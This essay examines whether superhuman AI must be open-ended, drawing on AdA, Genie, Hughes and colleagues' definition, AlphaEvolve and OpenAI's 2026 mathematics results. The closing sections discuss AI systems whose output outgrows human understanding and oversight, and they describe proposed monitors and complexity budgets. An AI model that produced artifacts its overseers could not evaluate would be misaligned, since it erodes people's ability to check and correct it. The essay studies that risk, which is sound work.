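Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written single-player tasks. After 23 practice tasks, everyone played each of the 30 tasks only once, because people can't forget a task and start again. They had one, two, three, five or eight trials at each task, and about 19 people played each combination of task and number of trials.

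AdA and the human players improved at a similar rate over repeated trials. AdA's median scores were higher, but the human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore also divided each group's results by that group's best score. This removes any overall difference in skill, so the study supports the claim that AdA learns in about as few attempts as people do, but it doesn't establish that AdA plays better.

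The 30 tasks were not a completely independent test either. AdA never trained on them, but Bauer and colleagues used its performance on hand-written tasks to choose training settings. A separate set of 1,000 generated tasks gives broader evidence, as AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80% of them.

AdA showed no sign of giving up early points to learn more about the rules, as a careful planner with eight trials might. Its first-trial scores were the same whether it had one trial or eight, although it was given the number in advance. This may be because its training rewarded points from every trial. AdA also stopped improving after 13 trials, until Bauer and colleagues trained a version with up to 24 trials and a longer memory. That version could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes.

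The task "Spacer Tool" shows how much AdA depended on its training tasks. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. People worked out that they could push the objects with a third one. AdA did not, even after a human demonstration in the first trial. Even the copy that had trained on the hand-written tasks failed. Bauer and colleagues note that XLand's generator almost never produces a situation that requires such a tool. But AdA solved a delicate assembly task that the human players could not, probably because it demanded very precise control.

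### Which ingredients made AdA adaptable

Bauer and colleagues trained agents on a pool of 200 million tasks and on a pool of 25 billion, with the same number of training steps. Agents trained on the larger pool scored better on the test tasks, particularly those where agents did worst, and the gain was greater for the larger of two networks. The larger pool had more worlds as well as more games, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

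Bigger networks also adapted better after the same number of steps, but for a fixed amount of computation, a medium-sized network with 57 million memory parameters did best. The complexity of the world seemed to limit how large a network could usefully be. When every task took place in the same empty room, performance fell as networks grew beyond 42 million memory parameters, but in varied terrain it kept improving up to at least 75 million, the largest size in that test. This evidence is only suggestive, because agents in the two settings had different teachers.

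AdA's results provide no evidence in favour of competition. The version in the human study trained alone. Another version spent half its training on two-player tasks, but both players always shared a goal. It learned to divide work with a copy of itself and did much better than when its partner acted at random. That comparison shows that a capable partner helps during a task, but not whether training with partners made AdA more general. Bauer and colleagues suggest that multi-agent settings may be important for further scaling because their complexity has no fixed limit, but they did not test this with rivals.

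XLand and AdA provide good evidence that training on tasks carefully selected from a large pool can produce agents that handle new games and even new rules. Unlike AlphaStar, these agents learned without human demonstrations. But their designers still supplied a lot of human knowledge by choosing the objects, relations and rules used to build every task.

### From a hand-built simulator to Genie

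A model that generates whole worlds could remove that limit. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its world model Genie 2, it wrote that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had traditionally held back more general agents for 3D worlds. Genie creates an explorable scene from a text description or image, then generates what the user sees in response to each action. The NeurIPS keynote abstract *Genie 3* reports that Genie 2's successor, Genie 3, ran in real time at 24 frames per second and kept a scene consistent for several minutes. The abstract presents such worlds as an unlimited curriculum for agents.

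*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Selected testers got a preview first. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on 18 November that it was open to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan. Jakob Bauer and Jack Parker-Holder, who both worked on AdA, are among the contributors to Genie 4.

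Genie 4 offers far more visual variety than XLand, but it can't yet replace XLand in AdA's training method. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of about a minute of continuous interaction, enough for only one of AdA's 40-second trials. Objects can change or drift as a session goes on, and modelling several independent agents remains a research problem. XLand's simulator also tracks every object's exact position, so it can calculate the reward and restart a task from the same position. In a generated world, another system would have to determine from the images whether the agent had succeeded.

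DeepMind has used Genie 3 to test SIMA, its agent for carrying out instructions in 3D worlds. The world model was not given SIMA's goals and responded only to its actions, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. This prevents the model from simply showing the result SIMA is trying to achieve. But Google DeepMind's page still lists training agents such as SIMA as a future application for Genie 4, and it gives no scores for agents in Genie 4's worlds.

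A high score would also be harder to interpret than AdA's. SIMA 2, the newer version of the agent, uses Google's Gemini, a foundation model already trained on a vast amount of human text and images. It may therefore recognise a kitchen or understand an instruction without having learned to do so in a generated world. To measure what training in these worlds adds, researchers would need to compare the same Gemini-based agent with and without it, on tasks that neither version was trained on.

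## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

AdA could adapt to new rules, but only those its designers had made possible. Hughes and colleagues argue that an ASI would have to keep making discoveries without such a limit. They call this property open-endedness and define it by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce.

### Novelty and learnability

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as research papers or successive versions of a game-playing agent. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, artifact T. The expected error of that prediction is the loss, ℓ(t,T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

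- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T). An observer who stops watching always has something harder to predict ahead.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T). Watching for longer always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Some made-up loss formulas show how the conditions work.

| Loss ℓ(t,T) | Novel? | Learnable? | What it resembles |
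|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | Yes | Yes | An open-ended system |
| 1 + 1/t | No | Yes | A television showing random noise |
| T | Yes | No | A television switching between unrelated channels, each harder to predict |

If the loss is T − t, an observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 10 on artifact 20 and 20 on artifact 30. After the observer sees five more, the loss on artifact 20 falls to 5.

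Hughes and colleagues use two television examples. Someone watching random noise gradually learns that every picture is equally likely, and after that no future picture is harder to predict than any other. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, the viewer may continue to be surprised, but earlier channels don't help them predict the next one.

The definition also admits some systems that few people would call inventive. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each toss of a coin. The best guess of its future position is its current position, and the expected squared error of that guess is T − t. The counter therefore passes both tests. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the loss, so they could reply that nobody would care where the counter is. But this brings back some of the personal judgement that they wanted a formal definition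 to replace.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them, but for an engineering student the system is open-ended. It can also be open-ended for a limited time, until it stops surprising the observer.

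### Narrow systems and general ones

AlphaGo is Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system. The artifacts are the versions of the program that training produces. Professional players find its winning moves improbable, so it is novel to them. It is also learnable, because they can improve their results against it by studying its games. Even so, training keeps producing versions that beat them. Hughes and colleagues put AlphaStar in the same class. These systems are narrow, because the rules of their games limit what they can discover.

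AdA is broader but only temporarily open-ended. Hughes and colleagues attribute its plateau after about a month to limits in both the range of tasks and the size of the network. They write that with ten times as much computation, it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. POET, a 2019 program that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that cross them, has a similar limit. It moves agents between courses, and some eventually solve courses that agents trained directly on them cannot. But POET stops producing new challenges once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

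Foundation models are general but not open-ended. If a model can learn the patterns in a fixed dataset, an observer can too, and the model's output will eventually stop surprising the observer.

This comparison uses two different observers, which makes it less clear than it looks. Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo by what human players can predict, although they acknowledge that an oracle with perfect knowledge of Go would find nothing new in such a program. They judge foundation models by an observer who can model the entire training dataset, which no person can do. They also acknowledge that a foundation model may seem open-ended to people on a broad enough subject, because human memory is limited, but they reply that the model's limits become visible in narrower areas, such as planning. That claim was about the models of 2024 and doesn't follow from the definition.

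### From the definition to superhuman AI

The argument has five steps:

1. An ASI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an ASI must be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, and larger datasets are unlikely to change this. Good data may run out, and people seldom record in full how their ideas developed.
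4. An ASI will therefore need to create its own data, by forming hypotheses, testing them against evidence and building on the results.
5. Foundation models can steer this process towards discoveries that matter to people, because they have learned from human data what people find interesting. Earlier open-ended programs had no such guide.

Even if an ASI must be able to keep making discoveries, open-ended training may not be the way to build one. A university can teach from a fixed syllabus and still produce graduates who make discoveries for decades. Hughes and colleagues partly concede this, writing that any ASI will have learned from a finite amount of data, so a suitable dataset must be possible in principle. But they think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. The fourth step is therefore a forecast about how efficiently such a dataset could be collected,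 and experiments could overturn it.

The second step may also be too strong. To surpass people at invention, an AI has to discover more than they do over the same period, but it doesn't have to keep discovering things forever. If a limited period is enough, open-endedness is a matter of degree, and AdA is already open-ended over a month.

### Four routes to an open-ended foundation model

Hughes and colleagues propose four overlapping routes. One is reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions determine what it experiences next and the agent could also set its own goals. Their early example is Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft. A language model suggests tasks, writes programs to carry them out and revises the programs after errors. Voyager saves the programs that work in a library of skills, and the model's weights never change. They also suggest placing a "proxy observer"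 inside the system to decide what is worth exploring. AdA's training used prediction errors for this purpose, but a foundation model could judge what people would find interesting. This route also includes competition between agents.

In self-improvement, a model produces new hypotheses, criticises its own work and learns from the result, with help from tools such as search engines and simulators. It needs a reliable way to judge its own performance, which may be the hardest part. In task generation, a program keeps adjusting problems to the agent's ability, as XLand did. Foundation models could supply many more tasks by using the internet as an environment, or by generating worlds as Genie does.

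Evolutionary search keeps an archive of solutions, changes them and selects the best. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, but a language model can suggest sensible ones. By 2024, researchers had used evolutionary search with language models to find new results in pure mathematics, although Hughes and colleagues considered extending the method beyond particular domains an open problem.

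Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) took this route further. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. It performed worse when the models were given the same starting program every time, which is good evidence that the evolutionary process contributed something beyond the models themselves. AlphaEvolve is much more general than AlphaGo, but people still have to choose each problem and supply a way to score the answers.

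Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since left DeepMind and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, Salesforce's former chief scientist (Pratty, 2026, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*). In its launch announcement, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation" (quoted in The Decoder, *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*).

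### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected that progress from scaling alone, on passively collected data, would "soon plateau", but progress as a whole continued. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems without tools or internet access. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques. In August 2026, the company announced that an internal version of its model Astra had produced new results on ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000.

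These results don't directly refute the forecast, which was about passive data alone. Hughes and colleagues were right that laboratories would want more than passive data, and since 2024 the leading ones have added a great deal of reinforcement learning. It is hard to know whether scaling on passive data alone would have levelled off, because the best models now combine it with reinforcement learning.

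### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

The hardest case for the argument so far is OpenAI's release, on 6 October 2026, of 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

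*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. By comparison, The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours for its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A single prompt leaves little room for a population of agents or a growing archive of solutions. If an open-ended process was important, it probably took place during training.

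One reading that follows from Hughes and colleagues' account is that reinforcement learning supplied the experience they had called for. A model that attempts proofs and learns which ones succeed is forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence. Hughes and colleagues had also allowed that even a foundation model might recombine ideas in an open-ended way if it had an external measure of validity, and a proof checker is such a measure.

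The other reading is that pretraining and reinforcement learning on checkable problems were enough, with no open-ended process. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) writes that the system could be a real step towards general AI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that wouldn't work outside fields with checkable answers. An earlier post in his newsletter, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, gives some support to the simpler explanation. It notes that a previous OpenAI result came from step-by-step reasoning, without the elaborate search machinery of most existing tools for computer-assisted mathematics.

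To decide between these readings, we would need to know where the training problems came from. Reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of problems would eventually stop producing surprises, as AdA's training did. If the model or another program kept producing new problems at the right level of difficulty, training would be much closer to what Hughes and colleagues described. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it trained the model.

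Some of the manuscripts build on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results in the release, and the sign error in one withdrawn manuscript also invalidated the two that depended on it. In an open-ended sequence, each result should make others possible in this way. But such links are common in mathematics, and a few of them among 722 manuscripts can't show that the process would continue without people choosing the problems.

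The release weakens the case that discovery needs an explicitly open-ended system, at least in mathematics. It provides much less evidence about fields such as biology, where testing an idea may take months and no program can check the answer.

### When people can no longer learn from the system

The manuscripts were novel to mathematicians, but it was less clear that they were learnable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about the limits of approximation. Moshkovitz found the paper proving the conjecture impossible to read without AI help, but Astra could gather the relevant claims from different parts of it. Moshkovitz also expected that people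 would have a lot to learn from the new methods. One day is too short to judge learnability, but people may increasingly need AI help to learn from work that AI produces.

Hughes and colleagues treat this as a safety problem. If a system's artifacts become too complex for people to understand, people can't oversee it properly, and it stops being open-ended for them. They suggest tools that automatically explain a system's behaviour, or systems designed partly to teach their observers. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand major results produced by AI, which addresses the same problem after the results exist.

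This is a problem for the claim that open-endedness is essential to ASI. An AI could surpass every human at discovery and still not be open-ended to human observers, because they could no longer learn from it. It might be open-ended only for itself or for other AIs. So open-endedness for humans is better understood as a requirement for an ASI that people could safely use. Hughes and colleagues come close to saying this when they call solutions to such problems minimum specifications for any system worth building.

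*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger follows from the definition of open-endedness. Novelty means that some future artifact will always be less predictable to today's observer than the ones before it, so nobody can say in advance whether everything the system produces will be safe. For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might eventually find out how to make a dangerous virus.

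But the proof concerns an observer who stops learning. With the loss T − t, an overseer who examines every artifact has a loss of 1 on the next one, while an overseer who stopped at artifact 10 has a loss that grows with each new artifact. This favours continuous oversight over a single safety test before release. But the definition doesn't guarantee that continuous oversight will work. A loss of T(T − t) also satisfies both conditions, and it makes each new artifact harder to predict than the last, even for an overseer who has examined all the previous ones.

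Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety can't all be high at once, so designers have to limit at least one of them. They support this with examples, such as slower exploration in drug discovery, but don't prove it always holds. Their proposals include lightweight monitors that pass suspicious artifacts to more capable ones, and a "complexity budget" that keeps artifacts within what people can evaluate. Such a budget would directly protect learnability but would rule out some discoveries.

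They consider the objections that current systems are too weak to justify such limits, that too much caution would hold back progress, and that open-ended systems may be impossible to control anyway. Their later paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), calls for work on these risks before large-scale deployment.

Edward Hughes is more optimistic. In a 2025 talk, he compared self-improving AI to children, whom societies guide through education, institutions and norms, according to *2025 is the year of open-endedness* in the investor newsletter Air Street Press. The comparison supports keeping AI systems in close contact with people. But children take years to grow up, and keeping track of what they learn is easier than reading 722 manuscripts a week.
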